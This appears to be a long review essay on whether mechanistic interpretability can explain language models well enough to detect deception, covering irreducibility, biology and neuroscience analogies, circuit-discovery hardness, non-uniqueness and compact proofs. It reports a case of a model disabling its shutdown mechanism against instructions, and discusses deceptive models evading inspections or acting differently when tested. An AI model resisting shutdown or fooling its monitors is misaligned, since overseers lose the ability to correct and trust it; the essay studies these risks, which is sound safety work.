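For safety, developers need to know how a model will behave on inputs they don't have, often only in broad terms, such as whether it will try to deceive them. They don't need to predict every output, because they can run the model on any input they do have. Understanding the mechanism can help them predict behaviour on new inputs. In a comment under Park's essay, a reader named Erik gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Nobody can predict its individual moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked inside could predict that it would win. Safety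 therefore needs an explanation of the mechanism, at least for the parts that could produce dangerous behaviour.

Rule 110 shows that even a full explanation might not give the broad prediction. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld studied how often broad descriptions of cellular automata work. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. This worked for 240 of the 256 rules, although the new rule was not always simpler than the original.

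Rule 146 is one of their best cases. Its cells form patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a very simple rule. A block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1, so patches of 1s shrink from the ends and disappear. Anyone who only wants to know about the larger patches can ignore the apparent randomness.

However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof, and the predictable version of it that Israeli and Goldenfeld found is trivial. That version gives a block of five cells the value 1 if the block reads 01010 and 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so every block is 0 after the first step. Still, this establishes that something will never happen, which is the kind of claim Olah would like to make about lying.

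The physicists could try many groupings and keep any that worked. Safety researchers have less choice, because they need predictions about specific dangers such as deception. Wolfram makes a similar point in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*. He expects trained systems to contain "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple laws hold, but says it is unclear whether these will coincide with anything people care about.

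Wolfram is otherwise pessimistic. He trained very simple systems, some of them similar to cellular automata, by making random changes and keeping those that helped. The trained systems did their tasks but looked complicated inside. He compares them to a wall built from whatever stones were lying around, whose pattern has no explanation beyond the stones available. He therefore does not expect a "global human-level explanation" of machine learning systems, and he thinks that forcing them to be understandable would make them much less powerful. Researchers did find an orderly mechanism in the network that learned modular addition, but that network and Wolfram's systems are all small, so neither result is a very good guide to a frontier model.

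In the discussion under *The limited upside of interpretability*, a commenter named Beth objected that Park's argument proves too much, since people predict each other quite well from goals and habits. Park agreed. He said his main point was that it is hard to identify intentions from access to a brain, and that predictions made this way may not be guaranteed to hold in a new environment. Another commenter replied that almost no science offers guarantees. Predictability is a matter of degree, though the irreducibility argument treats it as a yes-or-no property. Chemistry predicts new situations fairly well, ecology predicts them badly, and it is hard to know in advance which of them interpretability will resemble.

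## Comparisons with biology and neuroscience

Biologists have never completely explained an organism, but they have learned enough about many organisms for doctors to treat disease. Interpretability researchers often cite this to argue that partial understanding is useful. Skeptics are more likely to cite neuroscience, where decades of measurement have not revealed how a brain computes. Both comparisons are partly justified, because evolution and training both produce complicated systems without pressure to make them understandable. But networks also differ from organisms in ways that affect the argument.

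### Treating a model as an organism

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They compare their tools to a microscope, features to cells, and a map of the connections between features to a wiring diagram of the brain. They warn against taking the cell comparison too literally, because cells are well defined and features are not. For example, one of the features they group under "Texas" responds specifically to Texan law and government, and it isn't obvious whether to count that as a separate concept.

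The comparison fits some of the connections better. In the circuit that finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" features promote "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". Biologists call this arrangement a coherent feedforward loop and often find it in living things.

Lindsey and colleagues also argue that researchers in a young science can make progress by describing what they find before they have the right concepts, as biologists did. They gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present a selection of these successes. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even in simple contexts. They say that if their present methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence of safety, because the methods could easily have missed a problem.

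Nanda makes the same comparison in his interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He uses "model biology" to mean studying a model's higher-level properties, such as whether it has goals or why it did something strange, with whatever methods work. He considers this a medium-risk, medium-reward option. He sees monitoring for misuse with probes that need little compute as safer but less ambitious, and full reverse engineering as riskier but able to achieve more if it works.

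One of his examples concerns a model that seemed to resist shutdown. Palisade Research gave it ten easy maths problems and warned it partway through that it would shut down after the next one. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even after an instruction to allow it. Sen Rajamanoharan, a researcher on Nanda's team, read the model's written reasoning and suspected the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When he told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. A biologist might study an animal's behaviour in the same way, by changing one condition and watching what happens. But Rajamanoharan needed only prompts and written reasoning, so the case supports model biology but not work on internals.

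Some philosophers recommend that AI researchers copy biologists' methods more closely. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that a sufficiently complex AI system is best investigated as if it were an organism. A physiologist might divide digestion into simpler functions, work out which organ performs each, and then check that the organs together would produce digestion. Kästner and Crook call these steps decomposition, localisation and recomposition.

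Kästner and Crook think safety requires an understanding of the whole system, because nobody can test every input. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers also found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which explains the mistake and helps predict similar ones. They discovered this without explaining the whole of CLIP, so the example is better evidence for partial understanding than for the holistic kind that Kästner and Crook want.

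Biology is also used to answer the complaint that interpretability researchers study parts too small to matter. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave Nanda a version he had heard from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that nobody would explain the Second World War with particle physics. Nanda replied that one could dismiss cell biology in the same way, yet chemotherapy targets cells that divide unusually fast. He also warned that people can easily invent an analogy for whatever they already believe. His better point is that networks sometimes have a single direction for something quite abstract, whereas no atom corresponds to the economy of wartime Britain.

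In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that a complex system has no single correct level of description. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a basic step or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and which is more useful depends on the question. Williams and colleagues therefore reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. Their reply works for the field as they define it, which includes research on large-scale patterns. But it doesn't show that neurons and circuits are a good place to look for deception, which is closer to Hendrycks and Hiscott's practical worry. Allowing several levels of description also makes complete reverse engineering harder to define, since an explanation could be complete at one level and leave out everything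 below it.

### Ninety per cent of the concepts

In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin says picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time "should help us muddle through" if developers combine interpretability with other techniques. The figure is an illustration rather than a measurement or a forecast. In the interview, Wiblin says researchers will probably understand much less than 90 per cent of what happens in a model.

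Even if they did achieve it, the benefit would depend on why they missed the rest. Suppose a model uses the concept of deception at ten steps. If a tool has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing the concept at each step, the chance of missing it all ten times is one in ten billion. But if the tool cannot read a tenth of concepts at all, and deception is among them, it will miss deception every time. The chance of that is about 10 per cent if deception is no more likely than any other concept to be unreadable.

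A 90 per cent chance of catching a deceptive model would be much better than having no check. It would not be enough for a guarantee, and the true chance could be lower if deception is harder to read than most concepts. Nanda also raises the possibility that there is no single "I'm lying to you right now" concept to find, because deception emerges from many simple rules of thumb. No one can currently say what percentage of a model's concepts a tool has found, since that would require a complete list of them.

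### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience's methods on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this processor, and Atari's early games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate the chip, record the activity of every transistor and disable any of them. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

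Engineering students learn a good explanation of how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction, such as one to add two numbers, decodes it, sends the numbers to an arithmetic unit, and can store the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead towards this explanation.

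Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether each video game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. That leaves at most 385 that mattered for some games but not others. Each of these does something simple, such as helping to add numbers, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because Donkey Kong won't start without it.

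The other methods produced similar mixtures of real patterns and misleading ones:

| Method | What Jonas and Kording found | What they knew about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong relationship | Those examined had no direct role in setting the brightness |
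| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products and reveal little about the flow of information |
| Checking whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Several influences, some of them real | The method missed a real influence in Pitfall |
| Summarising all activity as a few recurring patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but finding them does not explain how the chip processes information |

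Several of these methods closely resemble those used in interpretability. Disabling a transistor is like setting an activation to zero, and relating a transistor's activity to brightness is like labelling a feature by the inputs that activate it. The method in the last row describes activity as a sum of recurring patterns, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Its result suggests that researchers could find a feature that has a clear meaning and corresponds to something real and important, yet still not understand the computation.

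Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study shows a failure of neuroscience methods, since the chip does have a clear explanation. It is weaker evidence that large networks will stay unexplained. Jonas's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* had the stated goal of highlighting deficiencies in the "understanding" that such techniques provide. Jonas and Kording also tested what they call the naive use of these methods and simulated only the start of each video game the chip ran. They think disabling transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation. AI researchers can arrange something similar by choosing simple prompts.

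Interpretability researchers can also replace parts of a model instead of only disabling them. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones while the model was answering the question about Dallas, and it answered "Sacramento". Disabling a part shows at most that the system needs it, whereas this result supports a specific claim about what the features represent.

The chip's designers, however, gave it a hierarchy of modules. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain has one. If a language model lacks such a hierarchy, better methods might still not explain it as tidily as an engineering textbook explains a chip.

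Some scientists conclude that research on a system's parts needs more guidance from studies of its behaviour. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the microprocessor result sobering and questions whether examining processors is the best way to learn about the processes that govern behaviour. Williams and colleagues want interpretability researchers to make more use of unusual cases and patterns of failure, which can suggest what algorithm to look for inside a model. Black-box and white-box work can therefore support each other, although they also compete for funding.

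The study has also influenced biologists who work on gene regulation. According to *A dynamical perspective*, measurements of single cells have given researchers "incredible insight" into development and disease, but in many cases researchers still lack a satisfying account of the underlying networks. Skeptics and supporters of mechanistic interpretability could both cite this example.

### What better access changes

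A common reason for optimism is that AI researchers have much better access to their subject than neuroscientists do. They can read every weight and activation, repeat an experiment exactly and run many copies of the network. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda describes an experiment that nobody could do on a human brain. Researchers ask a model which sport Babe Ruth plays, but replace the activations in one part of the network with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part probably carries the relevant knowledge.

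However, Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their simulated chip and still learned little about how it worked. A commenter with neuroscience experience made a related argument under Nanda's 2025 post on deceptive AI. The commenter wrote that many interpretability researchers seem to assume that easy access to neural activity and unlimited experiments would solve neuroscience. The commenter thinks these advantages are important but don't remove the fundamental problems, which are basically the ones Nanda had described for AI. On this view, interpretability researchers can learn more from neuroscience's failures than from its successes.

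Some of the problems Nanda describes in the interview have little to do with measurement. Perfect recordings contain the necessary information, but researchers still have to think of the right explanation. They may not know what to look for, as with the network that used waves to do modular addition. A model also does many things at once. When it says Michael Jordan plays basketball, it may be looking up the fact, reacting to the word "Jordan", favouring a common sport and keeping the answer in English. A complete explanation has to cover all of these and how they combine.

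Access to a model's internals makes it much easier to test an explanation once somebody has thought of it. This was enough to explain the modular addition network, but that network is tiny. Interpretability therefore seems likely to progress faster than neuroscience, but nobody has shown that it will progress fast enough to explain frontier models.

In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park expects only a moderate speed-up. He compares Anthropic's plans to the Human Brain Project, an attempt to build a causally accurate model of a brain. He says that the project cost $1.6 billion and failed because the brain is computationally irreducible, and that almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it within about a year.

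The critics Park quotes give other reasons for the failure. The newspaper report in his essay describes a dispute over the project's leader sidelining scientists who study thought and behaviour. Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist at University College London, called the large simulation "radically premature". Even if the brain is reducible, a project can fail because scientists know too little about the parts or because its managers plan badly.

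The comparison with the Human Brain Project also fails because the goals differ. The project aimed to build an accurate working model of a brain, whereas AI researchers already have the actual network, can run it whenever they like, and still have to work out how it functions. The microprocessor study is therefore the more relevant warning, because Jonas and Kording also began with a working simulation.

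### Why medicine may be the easier case

Doctors can often treat diseases they only partly understand because they can see whether patients recover, and a clinical trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why. Researchers looking for deception in AI models often can't check their results this way. Nanda points out that a model that says something false might be lying, mistaken or following a rule of thumb. Until researchers can reliably tell these apart, they can't count how often a partly understood detector is right.

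Medicine can also tolerate more errors. A treatment that fails for 10 patients in 100 still helps 90, and doctors can try something else for the other 10. With a deceptive model, one missed case could be enough to cause a disaster. Models can be copied exactly, which is useful in experiments but makes this problem worse. If a detector misses a form of deception because it cannot decode how a particular model represents it, the detector will probably miss it in every copy of that model.

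Organisms don't normally adapt to evade biologists' measurements. Bacteria and tumours are partial exceptions because they can become resistant to antibiotics and chemotherapy, but they adapt to the treatment rather than to scans or other measurements. A deceptive model might have an incentive to falsify the results of an inspection if it had information about the inspection. Nanda thinks evasion is possible but very difficult, and says he would find it harder to fool a good brain scan than to fool someone reading his notebook. He thinks it is difficult partly because models get little feedback on whether they have escaped detection. Training a model against a deception probe would supply that feedback.

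Interpretability researchers also have to study new models every few months, whereas medicine keeps studying the same kind of human body. Wiblin asks Nanda whether methods that work on one generation of models will fail on the next. Nanda expects some general findings to last, such as the tendency to represent concepts as directions, but he wouldn't be surprised if deception looked meaningfully different in a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Researchers may therefore have to repeat some of their work for each new generation, and they most need to check the newest models.

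### What biology can say about the three predictions

The comparison with biology doesn't refute the infeasibility claim, and most people who make the comparison don't expect it to. Nanda says that what emerges in a network may be too complex for people ever to understand fully, but that biology is still a fruitful field. He also accepts the reliability claim. He likens a guarantee against deception in a neural network to a guarantee that a particular human "will never betray you", and doubts that methods other than interpretability can provide one either.

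The comparison is more useful against the low-returns claim. Chemotherapy shows that knowledge of small parts can be useful before anyone has explained the whole. CLIP's neurons are a more direct example because they are part of a neural network. But the low-returns claim compares interpretability with other methods, and biology has also had successes that didn't depend on understanding the mechanism. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, about a century before scientists discovered viruses.

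Park likewise argues that biologists' most robust predictions usually come from simple theories about the whole system. His example is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have roughly equal numbers of male and female offspring. If daughters are scarce, parents who have more of them tend to have more grandchildren, so the shortage corrects itself. The argument requires no knowledge of cells. Park admits that such precise predictions are extremely rare and cover very little of what an organism does, so a safety plan that relied only on such theories would leave a lot out. Whether interpretability can fill that gap with fewer resources than further black-box testing depends on how the methods compare on the same tasks, which cannot be inferred from the history of biology.

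## Mathematical results on the limits of explanation

Comparisons with brains and arguments about model size depend heavily on judgement. Some researchers have instead tried to prove how hard it is to find an explanation of a network, whether a network has only one explanation, and what a good explanation would guarantee. Most of these results concern small networks, and each addresses a narrower question than whether people can understand a frontier model.

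### The search for a small circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that still produces the network's output after researchers switch off all the others. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so researchers look for smaller ones. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient.

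*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a toy network with six parts and two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are 1.

- Part 1 copies the second input.
- Parts 2 and 3 each copy the first input.
- Parts 4 and 5 are each 1 if the inputs differ.
- Part 6 is always 0.

Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, and so do parts 4 and 5, so the network just outputs its second input. Part 1 can do this alone, which makes it a minimal circuit. Parts 2 and 4 form another, because they can do it together but neither can do it alone. For example, if the inputs are 1 and 0, both parts are 1. That is an even number of 1s, so the output is 0.

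An obvious way to find a small circuit is to remove one part at a time and undo any removal that changes the output. Here, that method removes part 6 and then stops, because removing any one of the remaining five changes the output. Checking every combination of parts would avoid this, and six parts have only 64 combinations. But 100 parts have about 10³⁰, which would take a computer checking a billion per second about 40 trillion years.

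Adolfi and colleagues study multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers of neurons and also a component of language models. They prove that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size in such a network is NP-hard, even for a single input. This means there is probably no fast method that always works, where "fast" means that the time grows as a fixed power of the network's size, not exponentially. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems that computer scientists have worked on for decades without finding one, so nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

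| What researchers might want | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size, for one input | NP-complete (NP-hard, but a proposed answer is easy to check) |
| The same, for every possible input | Harder still |
| A circuit close to the smallest possible size | No fast approximation, on standard assumptions |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete |
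| Any minimal circuit, whatever its size | Unknown |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential | Fast method exists |
| Neurons that respond to every example of a concept and to none of a set of other inputs | Fast method exists |

The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the method only has to be right most of the time. Finding a circuit that works on every possible input is harder, because each candidate circuit requires a further search for an input on which it fails.

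Researchers can quickly find a circuit with one essential neuron. They put the neurons in a line, keep only the first half, and check whether the output is preserved. If it is, they keep fewer neurons, and if not, they keep more. With 100 neurons, about seven checks find a point where adding one more neuron restores the output. That neuron is essential to the circuit, but many of the others may be unnecessary. The five parts left over in the toy network form such a circuit, though four of them are unnecessary.

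Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method, which removes one component at a time, is well suited to finding circuits of this kind. This would explain why researchers sometimes get interesting results and why the circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that no fast method is likely to handle every network, including networks built to encode a hard puzzle. Trained networks might be much easier. Finding the best weights for even a tiny network is also NP-hard, but developers can train enormous ones because they only need good weights and their data has helpful structure.

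Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far is against it. They point out that existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary, and that different methods disagree. However, crude methods could fail in the same ways even if the problem were easy. Adolfi and colleagues also defend worst-case analysis as a way to learn what is possible without assumptions about trained networks. Such analysis is a reasonable start, but it doesn't predict what researchers will achieve once they know more about those networks.

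Researchers might also accept a circuit that only approximately reproduces the network's output. The approximation results in the table mostly concern the circuit's size, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work. This is a large gap, because most published circuits only approximate the network's output.

Some NP-complete problems are manageable in practice. Researchers can translate the search for a circuit that explains a single input into a logic problem and give it to existing software, which solves many such problems quickly. They cannot efficiently translate the search for a circuit that works on every input in this way, unless standard assumptions about which problems are hard are false.

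Hadad and colleagues have obtained partial guarantees for small image-recognition networks. They used verification software to prove that each circuit's output stays close to the network's on certain images and on every slightly altered version of them. When they chose circuits by testing sample images alone, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent met this requirement, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits were only slightly larger. On a standard set of small photographs, they had about 19 components on average instead of 16, but took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second. Verification software does not yet work on state-of-the-art models.

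The hardness results are most relevant to claims about every possible input, such as Olah's hope of showing that a model will never lie. They are less relevant to the infeasibility claim, because a complete account covers all the neurons and doesn't depend on finding the smallest circuit. They also don't rule out a useful deception detector. Finding neurons that respond to known examples of deception is one of the easy problems, although those neurons may not respond to new kinds of deception.

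### When several explanations fit

In the toy network, 16 of the 64 combinations of parts reproduce the output exactly, and five of these are minimal. The output alone does not determine which of them is *the* explanation.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they used small multi-layer perceptrons that compute logical functions, so they could check every candidate explanation. They tried two common strategies, finding a circuit and then working out its algorithm, and proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Both strategies gave many answers. They found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under the usual swapping tests. The number of valid explanations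 grew dramatically with the size of the network.

A circuit can have two interpretations, even if it is a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 when both of its inputs are 5, and 0 otherwise. If 5 means "true" and 0 means "false", the neuron computes "and". If 5 means "false" and 0 means "true", the neuron outputs "false" only when both inputs are "false", so it computes "or". Both descriptions fit because nothing in the network determines which number means "true". This ambiguity is mostly harmless, since the two descriptions predict the same activations.

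Disagreement between circuits can matter more. Suppose the first input to the toy network records whether somebody is testing the model. Researchers who find only part 1 might conclude that the model ignores this information, while those who find parts 2 and 4 will see that it detects the test and then cancels the information out. This matters to anyone worried that a model might behave differently when tested. Describing all six parts would avoid the problem, so non-uniqueness is a stronger objection to partial explanations than to complete ones.

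One reply is that several valid explanations may all be useful, because someone who only wants to predict or change a model's behaviour doesn't need a unique one. But the explanations have to make the same predictions. Explanations that agree on the tested inputs could still differ on untested ones, where a safety researcher would most like to rely on them.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that non-uniqueness persists in Pythia, a family of research models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. Varying the inputs for a fixed task produced circuits with different components that did the same job. This supports the reply. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied defensible choices in the analysis, and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Both results could be right, since the papers varied different things. The second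 is more worrying for an auditor, because an equally reasonable analysis might give a different answer.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) suggests that the non-uniqueness of circuits also depends on the question. The paper tested every combination of neurons within the group that a typical study would report, using models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and substituting activations from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Some of the apparent non-uniqueness may therefore come from the tests.

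Separate networks can also do the same task in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, and all 30 were 100 per cent accurate. It then looked for the smallest set of neurons in each network that carried the answer, meaning that swapping in those neurons' activations from another sequence had the expected effect more than 90 per cent of the time. The set contained two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another with identical behaviour, so developers may have to check it again after retraining.

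The same researchers tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. All 144 of the model's heads would give about 2×10⁴³ combinations. Exhaustive tests are therefore possible in real language models, but only after researchers decide which components to leave out.

Non-uniqueness is only a small obstacle to finding a deception detector, which needs just one working reading of the activations. It is a bigger obstacle to showing that deception is absent, because a circuit with no sign of deception might be only one of several that produce the behaviour.

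### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Someone who understands a network should be able to prove things about it with less work than testing every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this idea to measure understanding. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the models were 99.92 per cent accurate on average.

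Each model has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. The number 20 therefore gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as 10, and the order in which the numbers appear hardly matters. Gross and colleagues wrote several proofs that the models reach a minimum accuracy, using more of this explanation in some proofs than in others. They measured the length of a proof by how much arithmetic it required.

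| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 per cent |
| Use part of the explanation to check groups of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3 per cent |
| Use more of the explanation and avoid checking every group of three | 2 million | 70.2 per cent |

The middle proof relies on the head taking a weighted average of what it copies. Suppose the input is 5, 9, 20, 12. If the model outputs 20 when the first two numbers are both 5, and when they are both 9, then roughly speaking it must also output 20 when they are 5 and 9. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number needs separate treatment because the model produces its output at that position.

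The shortest proof also treats all numbers well below the largest as equivalent, since the head puts so little attention on them. This is not exactly true, so Gross and colleagues have to assume that whatever they have ignored reduces accuracy as much as possible. The guaranteed accuracy falls to 70 per cent, although the models' actual accuracy is unchanged. A better explanation can recover some of the loss. The researchers raised the guarantee from 35 to 70 per cent, without making the proof noticeably longer, by using the fact that parts of the computation hardly vary.

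The benefit is much greater for longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The middle type of proof guarantees 88 per cent accuracy and takes under two minutes. Testing a random sample would give a good estimate of accuracy with much less computation, but it wouldn't prove anything about the untested inputs.

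### Why noise accumulates

The head's attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, or grids of numbers. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with its main pattern plus a small leftover. The leftovers have little combined effect in the real model, but the researchers couldn't explain why, so they had to assume that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless.

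A simpler example shows why this happens. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total is typically about 10 in size, but it could be as large as 100. Layers widen this gap between the typical and the worst case. If an error could double at each of 20 layers, the proof has to allow for it growing about a millionfold, even if it never grows in practice.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. If they are right, this supports the infeasibility claim better than the size of the weights file does, because it identifies something important that people may be unable to explain. However, it would rule out only explanations that have to support a proof. Researchers could still explain the main pattern and measure the errors without knowing why they stay small. That might be enough for many purposes, but not for a guarantee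 against rare deception.

Later proofs have covered somewhat harder tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to compare rival explanations of small networks that learned operations such as combining two reorderings of the same objects. Its own explanation gave shorter proofs and better guarantees than earlier ones. Earlier researchers had also described the waves a network uses to do clock arithmetic, but not how its middle layer combines them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that layer and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

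None of these proofs concerns a general language model. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach can scale, and say that much of the difficulty lies in getting a faithful explanation of a large model at all. A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove, which is harder to write for "the model never deceives anyone" than for "the output is the largest number".

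### Estimates instead of guarantees

One way to avoid the problem with noise is to stop assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, now tries to estimate a network's average output from its weights without running it. It aims for estimates at least as accurate as those from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as more concrete than its earlier ones and more directly tied to useful applications.

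In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that gives more accurate estimates than sampling for wide networks with random weights. The method follows an approximate probability distribution through the layers. ARC is still working on extending it to trained networks, and has made some progress with trained two-layer networks.

Even very small trained networks can be hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, ARC would consider matching sampling a "major research breakthrough", and it generally considers matching sampling easier than fully understanding the network. This is discouraging for attempts to explain GPT-1, which has over 100 million parameters, but ARC's standard is unusual, and a readable explanation could be useful without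 meeting it.

The intended use is closer to detecting one property than to complete reverse engineering. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. A million random tests would probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion uses. An estimate based on the model's weights might detect it, and people might not have to understand the calculation.

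ARC has also conjectured, roughly, that if a network has a property too surprising to be a coincidence, there is a reasonably short explanation that a computer can check. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a type of random network on which to study the conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, the explanation might be very hard to find, and it might be impossible for any person to follow.

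## Experiments that test circuit explanations and their scaling

Formal proofs about explanations cover only small networks so far. For larger ones, researchers can test an explanation on new inputs, or disable part of the network and check whether the result matches the explanation. These tests have often shown that an explanation was only partly right, or that it held only for the examples that suggested it.

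### Labels that depend on the examples

The usual way to label a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for something they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for BERT, an early language model from Google, using several collections of text. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer changed with the collection:

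- In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs.
- In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event.
- In online novels, they described a character taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

Someone who saw only one collection would have had a convincing label for the neuron. The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

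They also asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14 per cent of the random sets. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets furthest along a random direction in BERT's activations. There is no particular reason for a random direction to represent a concept, so a clear pattern in the top examples is poor evidence that a neuron represents one.

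This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection of text has its own region of BERT's activations. The sentences at the edge of a region therefore tend to resemble each other, just as the ten northernmost houses in a country are probably in the same village. The direction "north" doesn't represent that village, since the ten northernmost houses in another country would be in a different one.

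Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking labels on several collections of text. That would catch many errors, but newer tools have a similar problem. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, and could check each feature on every sum in a chosen range. The checks revealed numerous mistakes in labels they had based on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded only when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, so it would not respond to 7 + 8. They expect labels to be worse for features related to refusing requests, where nobody can list all the cases.

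A label can also be too general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Each feature that seemed to mean "say *during*" was active for only some of the prompts.

Changing a model's activations tests an explanation better than reading examples does, but researchers disagree about how to interpret some of the results. Makelov et al. (2023) argue that swapping only selected directions between inputs can make a false explanation look correct. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion would also reject good explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice come from how that team trained and evaluated the method.

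### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Before 2023, most circuit research on language models used small ones, such as a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, to study how it answers multiple-choice questions with a letter. Chinchilla scored 68 per cent on a standard test. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing, so researchers could not have studied this ability in the smaller model.

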